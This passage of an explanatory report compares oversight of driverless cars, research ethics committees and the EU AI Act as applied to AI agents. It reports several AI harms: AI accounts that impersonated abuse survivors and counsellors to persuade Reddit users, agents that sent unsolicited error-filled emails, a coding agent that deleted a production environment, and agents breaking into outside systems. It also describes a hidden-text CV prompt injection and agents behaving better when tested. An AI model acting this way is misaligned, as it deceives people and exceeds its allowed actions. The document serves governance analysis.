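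The review before deployment was very unlikely to find this fault, because even tens of thousands of test miles would probably not include a pedestrian whom another car has thrown under the vehicle. Supervision after approval did take the cars off the road, but only after 22 days, because the DMV relied on the company for the facts. The power to suspend is of little use if the regulator learns late what happened, and the present rules only partly solve this problem. They require a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the disputed movement in the Cruise case came after the first impact. The DMV can demand more data, but it has to know what to ask for.

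### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about its vehicles or to give false information. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act's standard is that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

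The Act has separate rules for the vehicle and the service. The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a vehicle after what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test, and a company must answer for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns. Interface explains that a person in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself is not criminally liable for how it drives. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

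As of December 2026, much of the scheme does not exist yet, so nobody can tell how often ministers will refuse a vehicle or how they will measure a careful driver. The first operational parts to take effect concern taxi-style and bus-style passenger services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026. Ministers will use them to decide which vehicles to authorise and may also use them to monitor vehicles afterwards, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to Parliament's Transport Committee, mentions a yearly evaluation of each fleet and gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. A 2018 law allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated,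 but they had listed none by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

### What test miles can prove

According to Sidley, California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles. Sidley contrasts this rule with research suggesting that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. The reasoning behind such figures applies to any system tested by running it.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, a tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a result had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit lies where

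(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The marketplace's payment agent needed 1,500 clean transfers by the same rule, since 3 divided by 0.002 is 1,500.

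Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes roughly 4.7.

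| Clean test | Failure rate it cannot rule out | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 60 crashes per million miles | About 30 times the human rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | No worse than human drivers |
| 300 agent tasks | 1% | 100 failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day |
| 30,000 agent tasks | 0.01% | One failure a day at 10,000 tasks a day |

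California's 50,000 miles therefore cannot show that a car is as safe as a person, and the rules do not require the miles to be free of crashes. The requirement does filter out bad systems, since a car that crashes once every 10,000 miles has less than a 1% chance of covering 50,000 without a crash. The driving also produces records for the DMV to study, while a safety driver limits the harm. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in May 2026, would bar states from restricting the introduction of cars whose makers have developed a safety case. If it passed, California might have to drop the mileage rule and rely more on the companies' arguments.

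Stronger evidence comes from cars already in service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. It estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own staff made the comparison, and the company updates it on its website. They published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Outsiders can check much of the crash data because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The human crash rate takes more judgement, because people leave many minor crashes unreported and researchers have to estimate how many.

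Serious injuries are common enough among human drivers for 127 million miles to reveal a large difference, but deaths are too rare. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 3/*n* rule means the death rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure.

### Staged permission for software agents

If a developer tests an office agent on 300 tasks and sees no failures, and customers then give it 10,000 tasks a day, the test result is still consistent with about 100 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, and many failures may be trivial, but the test cannot show whether either is true. Sample size is a smaller obstacle for software than for cars, because a developer can run 30,000 tasks in a weekend and no carmaker can drive 275 million miles in that time.

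Matching the test to real use is the harder condition. The 3/*n* rule assumes that test tasks come from the same mix as real ones, that the system stays the same, and that the tester notices every failure. Three hundred polite refund requests are poor evidence of how an agent will handle a fraudster who keeps rewording a request until it works. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use. And if the developer replaces the underlying model, the earlier test results are for a different system.

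Staged permits suit cars for reasons that do not apply to most software agents. A company can draw a car's operating area on a map, but an agent with a web browser can reach almost any site. Governments have counted road deaths for decades, while few firms know how often their clerks send a file to the wrong person, so there is no measured standard for an agent that is "as good as a careful human". A crash also leaves wreckage and usually witnesses, whereas an agent that wrongly rejects a claim may leave only a line in its owner's log, and the customer may never learn of the mistake. A second agency had seen the full video of the Cruise collision, but an agent's error may have no video and no second agency to review it. Interface concedes that vehicles differ from agents in having a physical body and a narrower scope. Reed and colleagues add that rules for machines such as self-driving cars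 are specific to one activity, so it is hard to generalize from them.

A company can supply some of what is missing. Suppose the marketplace has a clerk approve every payment its agent makes at first, then stops requiring approval below a limit, and raises the limit as the agent's record grows. The agent's permissions would serve as its operating area, and the clerks' error rate, measured before the agent starts, would serve as the human baseline. Customers would need a way to report mistakes without going through the agent.

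Even then, the company would gather evidence fastest on refunds, where it needs it least. At 20,000 refunds a month, one month without an error would put the error rate below about 0.015%. At 200 large transfers a month, reaching the same assurance would take more than eight years without an error, so the clerk should keep approving transfers long after the agent starts issuing refunds on its own. Nobody could write down an operating area for a general-purpose agent, and weapons reviewers would likewise have no intended use to examine.

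## Research ethics committees and the Reddit persuasion experiment

A committee at the researchers' university or hospital reviews most experiments on people before they begin. In April 2024 a committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a proposal to post AI-written arguments on the discussion site Reddit and advised changes. The researchers ran the experiment, and it caused a scandal.

### How the committees work

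A research ethics committee protects the people whom researchers study. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule sets the requirements for federally funded research. Each committee has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Researchers must apply to the committee if they want to draw general conclusions by interacting with living people or using identifiable private information about them.

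Research ethics committees review riskier studies more closely. Some low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys, is exempt. One experienced member can approve certain studies of minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people face in daily life, and the full committee reviews the rest. The committee can demand changes, refuse approval or stop an ongoing study. Researchers need its agreement before they change an approved plan, except to remove an immediate danger.

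Institutional biosafety committees do a similar job for laboratory work with engineered genes and microbes. Under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, each committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Work on harmless strains may be exempt, but work with dangerous pathogens needs prior approval from the committee, which can refuse it. A few kinds of experiment also need the NIH's approval.

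In an executive order on 5 May 2025, President Trump gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a federal policy on the most dangerous biological research. The policy was due to take effect the next day. Under it, researchers would flag risky work on pathogens and toxins, their institution would check the assessment, and the funding agency would decide whether to fund the work. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread, until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order left the NIH guidelines in place, so local biosafety committees kept their role.

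The Zurich committee had much less power than either of these American bodies. Swiss law requires authorisation from a cantonal ethics committee for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside that law, according to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). A faculty committee reviews those studies instead, and the university describes that committee's opinions as recommendations without legal force.

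### The experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers whom their university has never publicly named used AI-run accounts to compete for deltas. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method.

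Software first discarded posts that needed recent knowledge to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account published it, typically about 15 minutes later.

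The researchers had fixed this sequence in advance, so the system had less freedom than most AI agents. But the models chose what to say, including whom to claim to be. One account claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15, another wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient treated badly at a foreign hospital. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers said they used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, but 404 Media reported dozens of bots.

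A member of the research team read every comment before it was posted. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, this person was an approver, a human check that many companies promise for their agents. The check did not stop the false identities, because the approver worked for the project and was looking for content that the project considered harmful. In its instructions, the team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers* reproduces the instructions.

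| Treatment | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

These results are weaker than they look. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analyzed only 478 because the rest were later deleted. They compared the AI with whoever happened to be commenting, not with people randomly assigned the same task. Some forum members also questioned whether every poster was human. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, made no measurable difference, since the first two intervals overlap almost completely.

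### Advice without follow-up

The April 2024 application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, only one of which used AI accounts on forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and made three recommendations, which the university released after the scandal broke.

| The committee's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Justify the approach better | The researchers' response is unknown, and they later changed the approach |
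| Inform participants as much as possible | The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had collected the data |
| Comply fully with the platform's rules | The study broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and, its moderators say, Reddit's ban on deceptive impersonation |

In a complaint quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault Victims*, the forum's moderators say the university's ethics committee had considered arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments and a specially trained model without consulting it. The draft paper nevertheless stated that the committee had approved the study, and it left out the forum's ban on AI comments.

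Nobody on the committee had the job of checking whether the researchers took its advice. According to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. The university concluded that the researchers were responsible, and said that none of its staff or students was working on the project when it ran. The lead researcher could therefore take the committee's opinion elsewhere, after the university had lost the hold that came with employing them. By contrast, a driverless car company that leaves California still needs a permit to drive there.

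The university's current guide, dated September 2025, still leaves much of the follow-up to researchers. One group application can cover several studies for up to four years, including some not yet planned in detail. If the plan changes, researchers must apply again only if the change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they decide for themselves whether it does. This spares the committee many trivial requests, but it relies on the judgment of the people who want the change. Letting a weapons developer decide whether an update is substantial has the same weakness.

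### Disclosure and its consequences

The experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it, as they had planned to do once it ended. They wrote to the moderators, who told the forum on 26 April 2025. Reddit later said it had already identified most of the accounts but had not known they belonged to an experiment. The draft paper reports that forum users never voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments.

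The researchers at first defended themselves by saying that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university had already investigated the moderators' complaint and given the principal investigator a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the project was no longer its responsibility. But it refused to oppose publication. In a reply that the moderators posted and Retraction Watch quoted in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), it described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing the results was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights".

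That reply applied proportionality to the wrong decision. The forum had already been harmed, and the university was weighing only the further harm of publication. The committee should have applied the test before the first comment was posted, when it could have asked whether a less harmful study would do. Two other studies used designs that might have served. OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without contacting anyone. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers recruited people who consented to take part in conversations but did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. An Oxford University ethics committee and a board at the UK's AI Security Institute approved that work.

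The Zurich team argued that paid volunteers know they are being observed, so they may react differently from people arguing on a forum in their own time. That is a fair scientific point and may justify some deception, but it doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim to be rape survivors, or why the researchers could not have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused, though they also say they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

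Within days the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they had stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university opened an internal investigation and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments. The September 2025 guide does not mention consulting online communities, though the committee may raise it in other ways.

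### People who never signed up

Ethics committees work best when researchers recruit their subjects. A recruited subject reads an information sheet, can refuse, knows whom to call and can withdraw. The members of r/changemyview had none of these protections. In such cases, the committee usually decides on the subjects' behalf whether consent can be waived. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), an early paper on using bots in field experiments, notes that the Common Rule allows a waiver when risks are extremely low and consent is hard to obtain.

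In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst described how she would have applied such a standard. She would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, whether the knowledge was worth the waiver, and whether participants would learn the truth as soon as possible and could then withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She thought the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have foreseen this.

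Individual consent would not have addressed all of the harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. A loss of trust harms every member, including those who never encountered one of the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the released comments, makes a similar point about harm to communities and suggests consulting them in advance, disclosing AI authorship and banning false identities in places meant for deliberation.

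Biosafety committees include outside members to represent the neighbours, because an escaped microbe can infect people who have nothing to do with the laboratory. An agent with an email account or a login can also reach strangers, so a committee that reviews agent experiments should include someone to represent them.

### Agents that write to strangers

Sage, a nonprofit organisation, runs the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies each operate a computer and pursue goals that Sage sets. In December 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and sent him an unsolicited letter of thanks. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Other well-known programmers received similar messages. That autumn, by Sage's account,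 the project's agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or made-up claims. After Pike's complaint, Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

No ethics committee is known to have examined the AI Village, and a private nonprofit generally does not need such a review. A committee might well have approved the kindness goal because it sounds harmless. One unwanted email does very little harm, so full review of each new goal would be disproportionate. A rule that agents may draft messages to strangers but not send them would have prevented the episode with almost no downside.

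*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* shows that researchers can involve outsiders more carefully. To test a system that writes scientific papers, the team submitted some of its work to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where unpaid reviewers would assess it. The paper reports that an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the plan and that the conference's leaders cooperated. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI and could decline to review them, but they did not know which ones, so the test kept its scientific value. The team withdrew the AI's papers afterwards.

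Many experiments never go before an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of the Reddit-based studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar, though most such studies only involve reading posts. Companies have even less reason to seek review, because they can treat an experiment as product testing. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether their moods would change. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that its committee did not need to review the study because he had not helped collect the data. Ethics committees usually don't review company tests of agents either, including the 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems.

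### Can committees keep up?

Critics of ethics review object that committees are slow and that few members understand AI. The Zurich committee meets about every two months and asks for applications two weeks beforehand, so a researcher who just misses a deadline may wait about ten weeks for an answer, and a developer could replace the model in that time. The objection about expertise also has merit, since even Hurst, an experienced bioethicist, doubted that she would have predicted the false identities.

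A committee could avoid much of the delay by approving limits on the system instead of each version of it. For the Reddit study, it might have barred the accounts from claiming any personal history or profiling users, and allowed them to post only where moderators had agreed. The researchers could then have changed models as often as they liked. Members need little technical knowledge to set limits like these, and they can forbid a model from impersonating a victim without predicting what it will do.

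Someone would have to check that the limits held. Suppose one comment in twenty claimed an invented identity. If a committee member read 50 comments chosen at random, the chance of seeing no such claim would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At two minutes a comment, the check would take less than two hours, and the member could do it in the first week, when the accounts had posted perhaps a hundred comments rather than the eventual 1,783. The member would need access to the accounts' output and the authority to halt them, and the Zurich committee's advice included neither.

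## The EU AI Act applied to agents

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities have the follow-up powers that the Zurich committee lacked. They can demand a company's records on a risky AI system, inspect it and order it off the market. But the company usually assesses such a system alone before it goes into use.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not define agents. It covers AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as decisions or content, that can influence their surroundings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents meet every part of that definition. An agent built on another company's model falls under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the finished system. Most duties for a system fall on its provider,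 which develops it and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer, such as a company that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

### Classes of risk

The Act applies proportionality by sorting AI systems into four risk classes, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most agents.

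| Class | An agent or model in it | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An agent that reads workers' faces on video calls to infer their emotions | Nobody may sell or use it, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | An agent that ranks job applicants | Risk management, human oversight, assessment before use, monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
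| Transparency | An agent that chats with customers | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | An agent that renames files | Only general measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose model (separate track) | The model beneath any of these agents | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |

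Most AI belongs in the minimal-risk class, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A system's class depends on what people use it for, and hardly at all on how much it does without approval. Nannini and colleagues, who sort agents into nine categories, find that a customer-service agent that issues refunds has only transparency duties under the Act, unless it helps decide on credit or insurance. An accounting agent that triggers payments is not high-risk unless it judges people's creditworthiness. The marketplace's payment agent would therefore stay out of the high-risk class whether it refunds $50 or wires $100,000, although the ARC framework would put both jobs in its top tier. A list of uses is quick to check, but it misses dangerous permissions attached to an ordinary job.

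The Act's rules for models partly make up for this. Companies have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause serious harm at scale. They must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing it. In an online answer about agents, the Commission explains that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that choice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. It can also test a model itself and request its withdrawal. But companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

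### The path for high-risk systems

Classifying a system as high-risk starts with its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider compares that purpose with Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, policing and access to credit. The employment entry covers systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. AI that works as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, is classified as high-risk under a separate rule.

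Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class, even if its use is on the list, when it poses no significant risk to people. To qualify, the system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. The exemption never covers profiling, which means evaluating people automatically from their personal data. An agent that files job applications by vacancy number could therefore qualify, but not one that scores the applicants. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning, which authorities can ask for, and registers the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept the duties to document and register.

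Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It must also reduce these risks and test the system against thresholds it has set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit.

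Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Oversight must suit the system's autonomy, risks and setting. For the applicant-ranking agent, a recruiter would need to see why an application received its rank, reorder the list and reopen a rejection. The provider builds these controls, and the deployer must assign competent, trained people to use them.

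Before a system is sold or first used, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider carries this out alone for every Annex III use except biometrics, such as face recognition. It checks its quality management, technical documents and development process, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. An outside testing organisation, called a notified body, may have to take part for biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification. Legislators limited the role of notified bodies because professional certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. Most Annex III systems therefore get no outside review before deployment, though providers that break the rules face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

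Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from deployers that are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, or businesses that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They must notify the authority of the result before first use, but do not need its approval. A city council that uses an agent to rank job applicants must do this assessment, but a supermarket using the same agent to rank applicants does not have to. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticises this gap. Data protection law still applies to the supermarket, and often requires a separate impact assessment.

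A provider can voluntarily involve an authority earlier by joining a regulatory sandbox, where the two agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time. The provider can use the authority's exit report as evidence of conformity, and it is exempt from fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Each member state must open at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office may open another for systems it supervises.

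Outside a sandbox, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people must get those people's consent and submit a plan to the authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is normally considered approved. An employer would therefore need permission to test an agent that ranks job applicants on real applicants, but could put it into regular service on its own declaration that it complies with the Act. This is the reverse of the Pentagon's arrangement, which requires approval for fielding a system but not for testing it. The Act requires no such permission to test an agent outside the high-risk class, even if the test gives the agent live access to other people's accounts.

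After sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an illegally biased ranking could qualify. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. The system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

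### An office agent starts to rank applicants

Suppose a logistics company with 180 employees subscribes to an office agent. The vendor advertises it for email, calendars and documents, and runs it on a model rented from a third company. At first the Act requires little beyond telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI. In March 2028 the company receives 400 applications for five driving jobs. A manager connects the agent to the recruitment mailbox and tells it to score every applicant and send her the best 20.

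The agent now has a use listed in Annex III, and scoring people is profiling, so no exemption applies. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider, a rule that Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, also applies to customers who repurpose another company's system. The logistics company is therefore both provider and deployer of the ranking agent. It should have finished the following work before the manager sent her instruction:

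1. Describe the new purpose and its risks, including foreseeable misuse such as rejecting the other 380 applicants unread. One risk peculiar to such agents is that an applicant may hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the agent to put that CV first.
2. Test the agent for accuracy and bias, and give the recruiter controls to correct or stop it.
3. Write the technical documents, for which a company of this size may use a simplified form.
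4. Complete the internal conformity assessment, sign the declaration and register the agent.
5. Tell applicants that the company is using a high-risk AI system in decisions about them.

No authority has to approve any of this. A rejected applicant could later ask the company to explain the agent's role in the decision.

The vendor knows the agent far better than the logistics company does. Under the 2026 amendments, it must hand over technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Any cautious vendor will include this prohibition in its terms, leaving the customer with the provider's duties but without the vendor's knowledge of the agent. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on such information between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but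 it is unclear how this would work when a supplier has prohibited the use. Most companies in this position would do better to buy a specialised recruitment tool whose vendor has already done the assessment. They would then have only a deployer's duties, which is probably proportionate.

Applying the Act's rule on "modifying the intended purpose" depends on someone noticing the change. A manager who asks an agent to evaluate job applicants may see her instruction as ordinary office work, and a single prompt doesn't look like the product redesign that the phrase suggests. Nobody files a form, and the authority has no database entry to check. The vendor could set the agent to pause whenever someone makes such a request, a control at the point of action like those in Singapore's framework for agents.

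If the manager had given the same instruction in March 2027, the high-risk rules would apparently not have applied to the agent in December, because they cover systems already in service only after a significant change in design. The European Union did not specify whether a vendor's switch to a new model counts as such a change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

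### Purpose, misuse and probability

Federico Faroldi, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Pavia and served on a working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, believes the problem goes deeper than unclear wording. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026), he argues that a risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probabilities can be estimated, and that agents undermine all three conditions.

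A general agent is meant to do whatever its user wants, so "helping users" is too broad a purpose to reveal any particular risk, and a narrower one would misdescribe the product. This is true of the office agent in its original form. Once the manager asks it to score drivers, however, its purpose is specific enough for the company to ask which applicants it might wrong and how. The Act's approach suits this new use, but whether its duties are triggered depends on a person who may not know they exist.

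Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, which people can misuse in a few ways, with a coding agent, which can combine actions in sequences that nobody anticipated. A provider can still foresee kinds of attack, such as hidden text on a CV, without listing every version. It can also limit the damage from unforeseen sequences. If the ranking agent can only read one folder and write one list, no combination of steps will let it email the applicants. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits in software outside the model, so that the model cannot bypass them. These limits also reduce the agent's generality, which is what the customer paid for.

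Probability is harder to assess because an agent's errors build up over a task. If an agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, a reviewer who samples single steps will find it 99.9% reliable, but the chance of at least one breach in a 50-step task is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Faroldi therefore suggests measuring how likely an agent is to break stated rules over its whole course of action in a particular environment. He accepts that this works for an agent confined to a fixed setting, but that nobody can estimate the figures for a fully general one.

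In his view, the rules on general-purpose models have the same weakness. They still require the company to foresee harms, and the code of practice relies heavily on filtering inputs and outputs, which may miss a harmful sequence if each step looks harmless. He would also have developers build general agents to recognise legal norms as reasons for action. But he also believes that observation cannot reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely behaves as if it did. A regulator therefore could not confirm that this approach had worked, so limits on permissions remain the better safeguard for now.

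Reed and colleagues object to the Act's detailed list of procedures because an official can confirm that a company ran a test or wrote a document without judging whether either made the system safer. They also warn that a company that monitors its system carefully creates evidence against itself, while one that monitors less can plead ignorance. Still, they consider existing regulatory tools suitable for agents if regulators cover suppliers, set standards for AI decisions and supervise systems as they run.

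### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody updates its software. Suppose the ranking agent records which applicants the manager rejects. After three months, it has learned that she dislikes gaps in a CV, and it gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

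The Act allows for learning. A provider can plan for certain changes in its first assessment, and these do not count as a substantial modification. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape a learning system's later inputs, and almost exactly that happened with the CVs. Whether the agent still complies therefore depends on whether the company set limits on what the agent may learn and whether anyone would notice if it exceeded them.

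The company could test the agent on 200 pairs of invented job applications, identical except that one in each pair shows a two-year career break. If the break made no difference, the agent would rank the application with the break lower in about 100 pairs, and in between 86 and 114 pairs in 95% of tests. A rise from 103 in March to 131 in June would show that the agent had begun to penalise career breaks. The company could then erase the agent's memory or restore an earlier version. The test costs little, but it finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for.

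Human oversight is also difficult when an agent's actions can't be undone. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that places orders or makes payments may have no safe state to return to when someone presses stop. They cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which by their account deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping the agent would not have restored the environment. The Act can be read to require approval before each irreversible action, because oversight must suit the system's autonomy and Article 12 already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. But nobody can rely on that reading until standards or courts confirm it.

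The table separates the duties in the amended Act from the changes that these authors want.

| Issue | In the Act | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose | Whoever turns a system to a listed high-risk use becomes its provider | Faroldi: a separate risk method for agents, and a study of other legal regimes for general ones |
| Tools and permissions | Cybersecurity suited to the purpose and risks | Nannini and colleagues: an inventory of every outside action, data flow, connected system and affected person |
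| Loss of control | Oversight suited to autonomy, and a way to halt the system | Gardhouse and Oueslati: technical standards that address agents explicitly, and AI Office guidance on loss of control |
| Divided knowledge | Written agreements between providers and suppliers | Reed and colleagues: far more exchange of information, and supervision in real time |

### Rules and guidance in December 2026

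The case for leaving the Act's text unchanged depends on standards and guidance that would explain how its broad duties apply to agents. If a provider follows the EU's harmonised technical standards, its system is presumed to comply. Standards bodies were aiming to finish the main standards in the last quarter of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The standards' delay was one reason for the postponement, but the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the standards are delayed again, providers will have to assess their agents in December 2027 without them.

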